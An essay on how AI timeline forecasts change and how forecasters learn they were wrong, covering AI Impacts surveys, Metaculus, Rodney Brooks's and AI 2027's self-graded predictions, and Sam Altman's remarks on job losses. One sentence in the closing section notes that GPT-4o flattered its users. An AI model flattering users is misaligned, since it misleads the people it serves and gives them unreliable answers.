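Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have changed greatly since 2022. AI Impacts asks when machines, without human help, will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey, and 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

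OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the 13-year change may be the clearest sign that deployment has altered experts' views about timing. But the surveys did not follow the same people. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey and drew them from more conferences, so the change in the combined date could reflect different respondents as well as changed minds. Researchers also saw new benchmark results that year, which they could have learned about without any public release.

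The wording of the question affects researchers' forecasts more than the year in which they answer it. The 2023 survey also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The St Louis forecasters made a similar mistake when they thought rain at one gauge was more likely than rain anywhere in the area. Next to a gap that large between answers to nearly the same question, a revision of five or even 13 years is weak evidence of how well anyone understands the timing.

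On Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. The change may reflect the question's peculiar conditions rather than a belief that progress had slowed. Among other things, a single system must pass a form of Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person) and learn to play the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. Developers may have no reason to build such a system, even if they could.

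A predicted date can also move later without any bad news. For example, a researcher who thinks the chance is the same every year can consistently keep saying "twenty years". To tell whether forecasters have changed their minds, we have to look at how much longer they expect to wait. If they predicted a three-year wait and still predict three years a year later, they have probably learned little.

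None of these dates has arrived, so nobody knows whether the new forecasts are better than the old ones. Researchers would have moved their dates whether they had overreacted to ChatGPT or learned the right lesson from it.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

Some people publish their forecasts in a form that would make it harder to change their minds unnoticed. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. For most predictions, he gave a date before which the event would not happen, a date by which it would, or both. For the least likely events, he wrote "not in my lifetime".

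Brooks's yearly reviews are much better than Musk's practice of setting a new date for driverless cars after missing the last one. But the format of his predictions favours a sceptic. A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than 2032" is wrong only if it happens sooner. It is equally correct if it happens in 2033 or 2090, so a long run of successes does not show that Brooks can judge when things will happen.

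The wording of the predictions also leaves room for argument. One of Brooks's 2032 predictions was for driverless taxis that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within a limited area of a big American city. Waymo now offers something close to this in several cities. Brooks has stressed that people still help such cars remotely when they get into trouble, and whether the prediction has failed depends partly on whether a car with such help counts as driverless.

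He also predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later counted large language models as fulfilling this prediction, although he admitted he had expected something different. Another judge might have said that language models are themselves deep learning, so the prediction was still open.

*AI 2027* was a harder test for its forecasters because its month-by-month scenario could turn out to be too fast as well as too slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published it in April 2025 to describe how companies might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Early in 2026, they compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress on their numerical predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and thought most of their other predictions were on schedule.

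At 65% of the scenario's pace, 24 months of its predicted developments would take about 37 months. This numerical result deserves more weight than the favourable verdict on the qualitative predictions, because judges have more freedom in deciding whether those came true. The authors also had an interest in the result, since the scenario had made them well known, but to their credit they reported that it had been too fast.

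By the time AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo already thought the turning point was most likely to come in 2028, a year later than in the scenario. He moved his date later again during 2025, then earlier in the spring of 2026. Revisions in both directions could reflect a sensible response to evidence or an overreaction to every new model. Distinguishing between the two requires a series of resolved forecasts, which the yearly predictions by Kokotajlo and his coauthors should eventually provide.

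Brooks and *AI 2027* made several predictions about products and how people would use them. The forecasters did not have to release an AI system themselves to find out that they were wrong, but they needed other people to release some.

### What changed Sam Altman's mind?

In May 2026 Sam Altman told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He said he was "delighted to be wrong" and that his "intuitions were just off", according to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*. He thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology. He has said that businesses adopted AI more slowly than he expected.

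Altman attributed part of the change to an experiment on himself. He let AI answer his messages and emails, with the replies labeled as coming from "Sam's AI", but pulled back almost immediately. He found that he did not want to hand over his dealings with other people, which take up a huge amount of his time. This reluctance, rather than the quality of the answers, was the main problem.

Altman's experiment is weak evidence about entry-level jobs. The head of a company spends his time on relationships and decisions that a junior employee may never deal with. He can also refuse to automate his own work, while a trainee whose employer wants to save money cannot. Altman could also have tried the experiment much earlier, with any assistant good enough to draft an email.

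The better evidence was that the job losses he expected had not appeared, even though ChatGPT had been available for three and a half years. No laboratory test could have shown what employers would do with such systems over that time. This is a fairly good example of deployment correcting a forecast about consequences, and of someone admitting the error in public. But the correction was slow, and it was also lucky, because if his forecast had been right, people would have found out by losing their jobs.

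It is also hard to say how wrong Altman was. He does not seem to have published a forecast with a number and a date to check, and he gave his deadline, "by now", only after it had passed. The losses may still come, in which case he was early. He also said he did not expect the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about. That is a new forecast, again with no date, and his company benefits if employers and workers are less afraid of its products.

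### Comparing ways to expose a mistake

Besides deployment, forecasters can learn that they are wrong from scored short-range forecasts, like those of the Good Judgment Project and the benchmark tournaments, and from controlled trials. Trials can reveal mistakes that daily experience hides. METR's trial, for example, found that programmers were wrong to think AI had made them faster.

| Method | What it can show to be wrong | How soon | Risk |
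|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Beliefs about how a system behaves, how people use it and, eventually, what it changes | Days for an obvious fault; years for effects on jobs | Users and others may suffer harm, some of it permanent |
| Scored short-range forecasts | Overconfidence, and beliefs about abilities and the pace of progress | Weeks to about a year | Very little from the forecasting itself |
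| Controlled trials | Beliefs about cause and effect, such as whether a tool saves time | Usually months | Mostly limited to the participants, if researchers keep the system contained |

Some of these results are easier to dismiss than others. Anyone could see that GPT-4o flattered its users, but the effect of AI on employment is harder to observe directly because wages, interest rates and company profits change at the same time. A forecaster can always attribute a failed prediction to one of them.

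Writing the forecast down first removes some of these excuses and takes almost no effort. If Altman had published a probability and a date for entry-level job losses when ChatGPT came out, he could have scored his forecast against the same three and a half years of use.
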